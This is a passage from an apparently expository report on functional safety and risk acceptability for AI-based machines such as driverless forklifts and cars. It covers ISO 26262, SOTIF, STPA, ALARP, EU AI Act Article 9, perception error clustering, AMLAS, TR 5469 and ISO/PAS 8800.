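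*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) places braking and steering at ASIL D but perception software at ASIL B. The lower grade seems odd, because reliable brakes can't prevent a collision if the software doesn't detect the pedestrian. It may be because ISO 26262 lets designers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements at ASIL B, such as a camera channel and a radar channel. The safety of that split depends on the two channels not missing the same pedestrian.

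### Controllability without a driver

The 2018 paper on control design predicts that controllability will rise to C3 for most hazards from automation Level 3 upwards, since the person on board may be unable to drive, for example because they are blind or have never learned. At Level 3 the car drives itself but can ask a person to take over, and at Level 4 it needs nobody within its operational design domain. Engineers can still complete the analysis, as *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) did for a Level 4 vehicle that guards roadworks on motorway hard shoulders. But if controllability is nearly always C3, it no longer helps to distinguish one hazard from another.

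It also makes cars more expensive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that existing parts that the driving system relies on inherit higher grades than their designers planned for, so engineers have to analyse them again.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to supplement controllability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, before the fault can cause harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a course of action.

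They grade transferability from T0, the best, to T3, and compare the class the design is meant to achieve with the class the evidence supports. If a vehicle is designed for T0 but can manage only T2 where parked cars block the hard shoulder, it falls two classes short, and the claim is invalid for that situation until the maker changes the design or narrows the domain. This works well for exposing optimistic claims about fallback systems, but it is less convincing as a replacement for the driver's controllability in the grading itself. Controllability described help from outside the faulty system, whereas a fallback is part of the design, and the grade is supposed to set how dependable that design must be. Hauke and colleagues similarly exclude control components when judging whether a person can avoid harm from machinery, because those components might fail too. Predictability does not have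 this problem, since the pedestrian is outside the system.

### Danger without a fault

The forklift can fail to stop for a worker even when its camera, computer and brakes all work to specification. If a worker crouches beside a pallet wrapped in reflective film, the detector may mistake the worker for part of the load. No component has failed, so the event does not count towards the allowed failures per hour. Adding a second computer would not help if both ran the same detector.

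Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe ISO 26262 as "fault-oriented" for this reason. Car makers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for danger that arises because a function is not good enough for the situation, or because people foreseeably misuse it. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It sorts scenarios into four areas, here with examples for a car that brakes for pedestrians:

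| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | A person crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops |
| 2 | Known and unsafe | Tests show that the camera misses dark clothing in heavy rain |
| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | A person carries a large mirror across the road, and nobody has tested this |
| 4 | Unknown and safe | An unusual scene that the car would handle, though nobody has checked |

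Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They can handle the rain by adding radar or excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain. Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody can list what is in it. Engineers search it with varied tests, simulation and road data, and each discovery moves a scenario into area 2. ISO 21448 has no integrity levels of its own, so the maker has to set a criterion for when the remaining risk is low enough.

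The Act also covers this kind of danger. Recital 65 includes risks from the interaction between an AI system and its environment, and Article 9 does not require a component to fail first. But before sale, Article 9(2) covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, while makers following ISO 21448 also look for scenarios that nobody has foreseen. A court might well decide that a risk was reasonably foreseeable if an ordinary search of this kind would have found it, and a provider that never searched would find it hard to argue otherwise.

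ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, so it does not apply to the forklift. The machinery standard is not a substitute, since its software section, as DGUV notes, has no specific requirements for AI.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for hazards by treating an accident as a failure of control, rather than by starting from broken parts. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides the method into three steps. First, analysts name the accidents they want to prevent and draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. Second, they identify unsafe control actions. Third, they work out how each of these actions could occur.

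A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the forklift's brake command look like this:

- The controller does not brake although a person is in the path.
- It brakes when it should not, for example on a ramp with a raised load, and the truck tips over.
- It brakes too late, or it lowers the load before the truck has stopped.
- It releases the brake too soon, while the person is still in front of the forks.

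The list resembles the guide words. STPA differs most from a search for component failures in its third step. ISO 3691-4 lets a truck change the size of its detection zone according to speed, direction and the size of the load. Suppose the forklift picks up a long pallet and the message about its length arrives half a second late, which is within the delay that the network's specification allows. For that half second, the detection zone is set for a shorter load, and the end of the pallet can hit someone even though every part has worked as specified.

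The 2016 experiment compared STPA with two older techniques. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and trace the combinations of failures that could lead to it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each part and ask what happens if it fails. Twenty-one students applied the three techniques to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the techniques about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment was small and included only students, so it is weak evidence of how experienced analysts would do, and a longer list of requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

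STPA may also miss hazards that come from machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers how developers built the model and what its separate learned functions do in use. In the paper's comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. DeepSTPA's inventors ran this comparison themselves, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

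STPA has no grading step, so *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) recommends using STPA's results as input to the ISO 26262 hazard analysis, where engineers can rate severity, exposure and controllability. This division of work makes sense, but grading the late message would still not be useful. The remedy is a different rule for switching zones, since a more reliable computer would still apply the bad rule.

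### What Article 9 leaves out and what it adds

The Act has no integrity levels and leaves providers to choose their own methods and list the hazards themselves. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters classify them. Most of the requirements called for a process or a document, and only a minority dealt directly with a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data.

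A provider may still use SIL, PL or ASIL in its risk management, and it would be unwise not to for a safety function. But a rating such as PL d has no legal meaning under Article 9, so an authority need not accept it. Academic lawyers have begun to suggest ways of matching the Act's requirements to the level of risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria that tie the requirements on data, transparency, oversight and robustness to how severe and how uncertain the risks are. These criteria are a proposal for interpreting the law and do not include failure rates.

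Under Article 9(9), providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The engineering schemes tend to assume an average person. ISO 26262 assumes a driver with ordinary training and in a suitable condition, and the forklift was graded P1 because a pedestrian can generally step aside. A visitor on crutches may not be able to, so an engineer who graded the aisle for that visitor would choose P2, which gives PL e.

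Fundamental rights do not fit the schemes even with that kind of adjustment. Suppose the forklift's camera also records where each worker walks and how long they rest, and a manager uses the recordings to decide whom to dismiss. Exposure is continuous and the workers cannot avoid it, so F2 and P2 are easy to assign. Severity cannot be graded, because the scale covers only physical harm, from injuries that heal up to death. Even if someone picked a severity level, the resulting grade would be useless, because it limits how often the equipment may fail, and these workers are worse off when the camera works.

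## Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable

An integrity level contains a decision about acceptable risk. When the committee behind the machinery standard matched hazards like the forklift's with PL d, it accepted up to one dangerous failure in a million hours. Article 9 of the Act has no such table, so providers have to decide for themselves how much risk may remain. Other fields have rules for this, which differ mainly in what they compare the risk with:

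| Rule | Main users | Test | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | British workplaces and hazardous industries | Reduce the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth | Yearly risk of death no higher than 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public |
| At least as good | French railways | A new system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one | None |
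| Minimum endogenous mortality | European railways, mainly in Germany | A new system adds only a small fraction to the lowest death rate of any age group | 1 death per 100,000 people a year |
| Small permitted increase | US nuclear reactors | A change to a plant raises the risk only slightly | At most 1 extra core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years |
| Positive risk balance | Automated driving | Fewer people come to harm than with human drivers | None |

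The British limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say that industry widely uses the HSE document, and they describe three regions of risk. A risk above the limits is unacceptable. A risk below about one in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually expect it to be reduced further. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites with major accident hazards, traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. That document, available online from the British nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that limits can differ between industries because people accept some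 hazards more readily than others.

The test for the middle region goes back to a 1949 case about an unsupported tunnel in a coal mine. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second sensor on the forklift would last ten years and cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 20 workers. Over those ten years, it would prevent an average of 0.002 deaths. If preventing one death is worth €2 million, the sensor is worth €4,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer could refuse to pay €5,000 for the sensor. Under ALARP, the employer would have to pay that much, though it could probably refuse to pay €100,000. HSE has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross.

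According to slides by Bampton (2025), when HSE applies the test, it will not accept significantly lower cost as a reason for choosing a less protective design. A measure that every new plant needs may not be reasonably practicable on an old one.

The French railway rule depends on having a predecessor. Engineers can compare a driverless metro with an older line, but a robot that does an entirely new job has no earlier system to be compared with, and a dangerous predecessor sets a low standard. Minimum endogenous mortality sets a limit without using a predecessor. The European railway standard EN 50126 starts from 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, the rate for children aged 5 to 15, and allows a new system one twentieth of that, assuming that each person deals with about twenty technical systems. The resulting limit is ten times stricter than HSE's limit for the public, but a railway that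 meets it does not have to reduce risk further, whereas ALARP still applies below HSE's limit.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a reactor's licence, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC will normally consider a change that adds less than one core-damage accident per million reactor-years. It will consider an increase up to ten times larger only if the plant's total is below one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The operator must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins. NRC staff look at the effect of earlier changes too, because small increases add up.

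### From a yearly limit to an hourly rate

HSE's limits apply to a person over a year, while engineers grade safety functions by failures per hour. To convert one into the other, they divide the yearly limit *L* by the hours *h* that the person spends near the machine:

r = L / h

The limit of 1 in 1,000 covers all the hazards of a worker's job. A warehouse might allot a hundredth of it, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to its driverless forklift. A picker spends 2,000 hours a year in the forklift's aisles and an electrician spends 20:

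- For the picker, 10⁻⁵ / 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.
- For the electrician, 10⁻⁵ / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

Both people work around the same truck, so it has to meet the picker's stricter figure. The engineer estimates what fraction of dangerous failures would kill the picker. If one in a hundred would, the truck may have up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which falls within PL d. If one in ten would, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which needs PL e. The picker's figure also has to cover deaths that happen without any fault, such as when a working detector misses a crouching worker, so hardware failures can't account for all of it.

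The result is only as reliable as the evidence behind the conversion. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* describes how Britain's 1985 regulations limited radiation workers to 50 millisieverts a year. Scientists expected that dose to cause a fatal cancer in about 1 person in 1,600, which was within the limit of 1 in 1,000. They later reassessed the data, and Britain cut the dose limit to 20 millisieverts.

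### When a better average hides a worse risk

The principle of positive risk balance comes from a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving. It concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated cars only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. Whether a car meets this test depends on which drivers the maker compares it with, since the average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. British law instead refers to a "competent and careful" driver.

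Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, object that lower total harm can hide risk that has moved from one group to another. Imagine a city where human drivers kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and where automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a quarter. The pedestrians did not choose the technology and are not the ones riding in the cars. Koopman and Widen treat safety as a set of constraints, so under their view the city could require both fewer total deaths and no added risk to pedestrians. McGeorge and Glomsrud extend this view to all complex systems.

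But that second constraint can lead to more deaths. If the city keeps the cars off its streets until they are also safer for pedestrians, 30 more people die for each year it waits. Few changes in transport benefit every group, and anyone who divides the population finely enough will find a group that does worse, if only by chance.

This reply works well against a ban on all shifts of risk, but less well against a rule that protects a few groups named in advance. A maker that knows about the pedestrian constraint early can improve detection or lower the cars' speed before launch, so the city rarely has to choose between these exact cars and none. A limit on individual risk, like HSE's, also helps because it applies to each person however low the average risk is. The German commission recognised part of the problem too in its rule on unavoidable accidents, which states that those who create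 mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

### Whether cost counts under Article 9

The Act sets two tests in Article 9(5) but does not adopt any of these rules by name. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development.

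Read literally, the second test is stricter than ALARP. The €100,000 sensor is technically feasible, so the provider would have to fit it even if the risk were already acceptable. Other wording in Article 9 suggests a less strict reading. Paragraph 3 confines the Article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and paragraph 4 refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

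The drafting history gives some support to both sides. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the early versions. In 2021 the Commission proposed reducing risks "as far as possible", a phrase from medical-device law, but left out that law's definition, under which reduction stops where it would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible", and also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and measures to be weighed against the system's benefits. The final Act adopted "as far as technically feasible" but not the other two changes. Lawyers who think cost counts can therefore cite the removal of "as far as possible", while their opponents can cite the rejection of "reasonably".

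Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill the gap. In *Risk Management under the AI Act*, Göhsl (2025) approaches the subject through law and economics. On an economic reading, a provider adds measures until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads the high-risk rules as a form of ALARP, so a provider may leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. The forklift's maker would need neither version of the sensor on the economic reading, the €5,000 one under ALARP, and even the €100,000 one on the literal reading.

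The Commission has objected before to letting cost limit risk reduction. It took the United Kingdom to the Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in British workplace law, and lost in 2007. In 2010 it objected that the risk management standard for medical devices treated "as far as possible" like ALARP. ISO, the international standards body, then clarified that European law did not allow economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that notified bodies complained they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and that some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. This experience is a good reason to prefer the ALARP reading, because manufacturers will consider cost anyway and an inspector can check their reasoning only if it is in the file.

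### Who does the judging

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider does so first. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, which leaves providers responsible for judging the level of risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) similarly describes Article 9 as requiring a judgement without fully settling the principles for reaching it. It also distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. For example, warehouse pickers who need their jobs may put up with a forklift even if its risk is ethically unacceptable.

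A notified body, an authority or a court may review the provider's judgement later, perhaps after an accident, when a remote risk can look obvious. Company law guards against this kind of hindsight with the business judgement rule, under which courts ask whether directors acted in good faith and on enough information, and disregard how the decision turned out. Applying the same approach to Article 9 would protect careful providers and encourage them to keep good records. But courts have less reason to defer to a provider's view of acceptable risk, because pedestrians have not agreed to rely on the provider in the way that shareholders choose to trust directors with their money.

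### The draft risk management standard

The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), sets out a procedure for applying Article 9. Under the draft, a provider needs a policy for setting acceptability criteria, and then sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November.

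The risk analysis starts with the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and any characteristics that affect risk. The provider then traces a path from hazard to harm, which for the forklift could look like this:

1. The hazard is a moving truck that weighs several tonnes.
2. In the risk scenario, the detector mistakes a crouching worker for part of a load.
3. In the hazardous situation, the worker is in the truck's path and the truck is not braking.
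4. The harm is a crushed leg.

Separating the steps helps the designer see where to intervene. A lower speed reduces the hazard, better training images make the scenario less likely, a barrier keeps workers out of the hazardous situation, and a pressure-sensitive bumper can make the injury less severe.

After estimating each risk and comparing it with the criteria, the provider chooses controls in the usual order, from safer design to user training. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, says that this order comes from the standard and that Article 9 itself sets no priority. But Article 9 does reserve protective measures for risks "that cannot be eliminated".

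The provider then verifies the controls and evaluates the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then overall. The overall check matters because small risks add up. If forty hazards each give the picker a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year, the total is 1 in 25,000, four times the forklift's allowance. Controls can also work against each other. For example, harder braking protects pedestrians but throws more loads off the forks. According to VDE, the provider may not sell the system if the overall residual risk is unacceptable.

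Under the draft, damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure is relevant when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. A fault that wrecks a transformer would therefore count if the power cut could endanger patients, but the repair bill alone would not make it count.

### Should the standard set a level?

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) contains almost the same sentence. The Commission has not filled the gap either. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), it has presented no specific method for calculating risk in either its original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

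There are good reasons to leave the acceptable level of risk open. The standard has to cover both grid controllers and software that sorts job applications, and no single figure would suit both. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* presents flexibility as an advantage of setting goals for employers instead of prescribing what they must do. A fixed number can also lead a maker to stop improving a system once it qualifies. A committee of technical experts also has no democratic mandate to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

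The last argument also counts against the draft, since a provider's managers have no such mandate either. Without a set level of acceptable risk, two makers of similar forklifts can follow the same standard and accept very different risks, and one of them can choose a criterion that its forklift already meets. An authority can check that the criterion is documented and consistently applied, but it has little basis for calling the criterion too lax.

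The draft tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", meaning generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find a similar definition by the Commission so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the concept a "pressure valve", since a provider that meets it can say it has done everything possible. It also questions whether standards bodies and large technology companies have the expertise or legitimacy to decide when risks to rights are acceptable.

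HSE's approach is a reasonable compromise because it sets a numerical ceiling and leaves room for judgement below it. A standard for every kind of AI could not set such a ceiling, but a standard for driverless trucks could set one for physical injury. The draft allows for this by acknowledging that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular system.

### Putting fundamental rights on a risk scale

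Providers who follow the draft also need acceptability criteria for fundamental rights. Annex C gives non-binding guidance on how protection varies between rights and on setting criteria for "interferences" with them. Some interferences are lawful, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if those limits are provided for by law, are necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. The Charter allows no limits on a few rights, such as freedom from torture.

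Some risks to rights can be measured. If the forklift's camera misses 1 in 1,000 workers with lighter skin and 2 in 1,000 with darker skin, an engineer can reduce the gap. The camera also records workers constantly, and the legal question there is whether the warehouse needs that recording, and whether blurring the images or deleting them after a minute would be enough. A provider can rank those options by how intrusive they are, but it cannot identify a rate below which needless surveillance becomes acceptable.

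Adding up risks can also let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious wrong to one, and rights exist partly to prevent that trade. Teichmann points out that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) adds that harmonised standards are supposed to be technical and free of political judgement, which is hard to reconcile with setting criteria for acceptable interference with rights. Providers that treat respect for rights as a constraint, rather than as part of the sum, can still use the risk scale to estimate how likely the system is to violate it.

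## Assuring components that learn from data

Once a provider has set a limit for acceptable risk, it needs evidence that its system stays within it. Engineers know how to get such evidence for most of a driverless forklift. They can calculate how often a brake valve or a processor will fail, and they can review the controller's program line by line. The forklift's person detector is harder to assure, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with perhaps millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the network's outputs fitted the labels on a large set of images.

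### Why ordinary reviews and tests fall short

Engineers write conventional safety software from a specification, such as "cut the power within 50 milliseconds if something breaks the light beam". Reviewers can trace that requirement to the code that implements it, and testers can confirm that they have exercised every branch. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, explains what changes when software learns from data. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

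In a learned program, the training data replace the specification. Nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, so developers collect images, outline the people in them and train a network to recognize people from these examples. If none of the images shows a worker crouching beside reflective film, a reviewer cannot find this gap by reading a specification.

Fixes also interfere with each other. In a conventional program, engineers can usually add a measure against one hazard and test it separately. But if they retrain the detector on a thousand images of crouching workers, all its parameters may change, and it may get worse at spotting people on ladders. Ullrich and colleagues point out that when car developers fine-tune a ready-made network for a particular task, any earlier validation of the network becomes obsolete. Counting the lines of code that tests run doesn't help much, because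 a single photograph of an empty aisle runs nearly all the code in a typical network.

Learned components also fail differently from hardware. A relay can stick at an unpredictable moment, whereas a trained network normally gives the same answer for the same image. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) attributes an error to a weakness in the network combined with data that trigger it. Not every error makes the vehicle fail, since a car can lose sight of a pedestrian for a tenth of a second and still brake in time. The error rate depends on the surroundings as much as on the network. For example, a detector trained on workers in orange vests may do far worse in a warehouse where they wear grey.

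### From missed frames to failures per hour

Suppose the forklift's camera takes 10 frames a second, and the detector misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 frames that contain one. In an hour with someone always in view, the detector misses the person in about 36 of the 36,000 frames.

A single miss need not matter, because a truck moving at 5 km/h covers only 14 cm between frames. If the controller remembers people for two frames after losing sight of them, only three misses in a row are dangerous. If misses were independent, like rolls of a die, the rate of such events would be:

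36,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000036 an hour

Performance level d, the grade for the forklift's stopping function, allows fewer than 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour, so the detector is still 36 times over the limit. A miss by a working detector doesn't formally count towards that limit, but the limit is a fair benchmark because the worker's injury is just as serious. If it took four misses to create a danger, the calculated rate would drop to 0.000000036 an hour, which would seem to solve the problem.

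It isn't, because whatever caused one miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Let *q* be the chance that a miss is followed by another. The number of runs of at least *k* misses in an hour is then:

36 × (1 − q) × qᵏ⁻¹

| Chance that another miss follows | Runs of 3 or more an hour | Runs of 10 or more an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 0.000036 | practically none |
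| 1 in 2 | 4.5 | 0.035 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

All three rows describe a detector that misses 1 frame in 1,000. In the middle row, only runs of 26 or more missed frames are rare enough for performance level d, and the truck travels about 3.6 metres during 26 frames. A longer memory also doesn't help with a person the detector has never detected.

Misses cluster more or less strongly depending on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for car perception, compares two reasons a car might misjudge the position of an oncoming vehicle. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from one frame to the next, but if the other car's surface reflects badly, the error recurs in every frame. The paper therefore recommends a separate estimate for each condition, with an explicit formula linking errors in single frames to dangerous sequences.

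Some published methods skip this step. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) assumes that frames are independent when it estimates how many a detector needs to find a person. An example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) shows how large the resulting error can be. The car's tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector missed 1 frame in 1,000 independently, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻⁴², which is too low to be credible.

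Some evidence suggests that the length of the gaps between detections matters more than the average detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of an automated car following another vehicle. The car avoided more collisions as it detected the other vehicle more often, but the benefit levelled off once it did so about 75% of the time. The longest period without a detection had a much larger effect. The 75% figure comes from simulations of one driving task and won't carry over to a forklift, but a manufacturer that records only the average miss rate, and not the longest gap, is probably using the wrong measure.

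### Arguing from the data up

If nobody can review the detector's rules, the maker has to argue from how it built and tested the detector. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for doing so, together with templates for the argument. AMLAS, from the University of York, has six stages, which for the forklift would go roughly like this:

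1. Scoping: state what the detector must do within the truck, where the truck will run and which other protection it has.
2. Safety requirements: turn "stop for people" into something measurable, such as no gap longer than half a second in detecting anyone within four metres, whatever their posture.
3. Data: specify which images the requirements call for, then collect them and check them.
4. Learning: train the network and record why the developers chose this design.
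5. Verification: test the network against the requirements, using images kept away from its developers.
6. Deployment: install it in the truck and check that it still meets the requirements there.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, so reviewers can again trace the links, such as which images support the requirement about posture and which tests used those images. The second stage is the weak point. If the requirement omits posture, the developers can complete the other stages perfectly and still produce a detector that misses crouching workers. AMLAS also leaves the maker to justify the half second and the four metres.

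### How much to ask of the AI

TR 5469 approaches the problem from the other end, by asking how much the safety of the machine depends on AI. It suggests six usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A person detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A model that diagnoses worn brake sensors |
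| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make decisions about the function | A tool that sets the braking distances |
| B2 | Used only in development, without making such decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A camera that counts stock |

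It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are good enough for Class III. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that multiplies a network's numbers can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

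Together, the two scales allow Class III technology and learning in service only at level D, so the forklift's detector may not keep training in the warehouse. A detector at level A1 belongs in Class II if the additional methods achieve the necessary risk reduction; otherwise it belongs in Class III and is ruled out. TR 5469 surveys such methods but does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two competent assessors could disagree about how to classify the same network.

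A forklift's maker can often avoid that argument by using a laser scanner without AI to stop the truck and the camera only to slow it early. This moves the AI from level A1 to level C. The approach is harder for makers of driverless cars, because a simple scanner can't distinguish a plastic bag from a child, and a car that braked hard at 50 km/h for every object would endanger the people behind it.

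ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, whose requirements makers could claim to meet. The British standards body BSI says the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The committee registered the first part in May 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*). The German project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes this part as a set of requirements for use alongside the existing standards. The second part contains guidance (proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*). The third contains worked examples. Voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). A committee draft is an early stage, at which national bodies can still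 ask for substantial changes.

### Testing what the model can't do

Makers of Class II components have several additional methods to choose from, and each has gaps that another may cover.

In a robustness test, engineers disturb the input with noise, blur or a simulated sensor fault and measure how much the output changes. The results apply only to the disturbances they tried. TR 5469 warns that a network that performs well under random noise can still fail when someone designs the noise to cause an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice, or it can be a sticker on a real object. Developers can train a network on these altered inputs, but several published defences have failed against later attacks.

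Out-of-distribution detection checks for inputs unlike the training data. If the forklift enters a cold store full of fog, the check should flag the images as unfamiliar so that the truck can slow down. Ullrich and colleagues see this as a way to monitor the assumptions hidden in the training data. False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If it wrongly flags 1 familiar frame in 1,000 and the truck stops each time, the truck will stop unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. The check also can't help when the detector misses a person in an ordinary scene. Simple limits on brightness or contrast are unlikely to expose gaps in the training data, because an image can be unusual in so many ways.

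Developers can also have the network estimate its own uncertainty. Most detectors already attach a score to each answer, but a score of 0.9 is a probability only if about 90% of such answers are right. Engineers can calibrate the scores by adjusting them on test data until this holds. Calibration holds only on average, so a detector can be well calibrated for the whole warehouse and badly overconfident in one aisle. TR 5469 notes that networks often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But if none of the training data included a crouching worker, the networks may all miss one. Using different training data, sensors and development teams makes such shared errors less likely.

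Formal verification offers the strongest result, a mathematical proof. For a given image, engineers can sometimes prove that no change within set bounds, say 1% in the brightness of each pixel, will alter the network's answer. But a worker who crouches changes thousands of pixels by far more than 1%. These proofs are also hard to extend to large networks, and in late 2024 Ullrich and colleagues judged that formal proofs of safety could not be expected for the complex systems used in automated driving. Better provers would help with larger networks, but engineers would still lack a specification to prove, because nobody has a formula for all the images that contain a person.

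### ISO/PAS 8800 and an electric car's battery

Car makers have their own document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification, a format ISO uses to publish material before a full standard is ready. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried out a way for an independent assessor to combine ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 covers everything else, including ordinary code that prepares data for the model. ISO 21448 also applies if the function depends on cameras or radar.

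Their example is an existing neural network that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. The car cannot measure the charge directly, so the network estimates it from the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may go on charging a full battery until it overheats and releases gas into the cabin. The researchers designed a simple monitor without AI to run alongside the network, using voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to overheating.

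This arrangement puts the strictest requirements on the monitor, which engineers can verify by conventional means. It works only if the monitor can catch every dangerous error. If the monitor misses some, the network itself must meet part of the safety requirement, and engineers again face the difficulty of proving what a network will do.

Skoglund and colleagues tested the network on bad data by forcing single bits in its input to stay at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by faults in current and then temperature. How much a fault distorted the data was a poor guide to how much it changed the network's estimates. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other readings, but those temperature faults changed the estimates least.

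A range check would easily catch some of these faults. The network receives each reading on a scale from 0 to 1, so the check would reject a voltage of 0.4 that became 1.6 because the eleventh bit of the stored number stuck at 1. A high bit stuck at 0 is harder to catch because it shrinks the reading almost to zero, which is still within the range.

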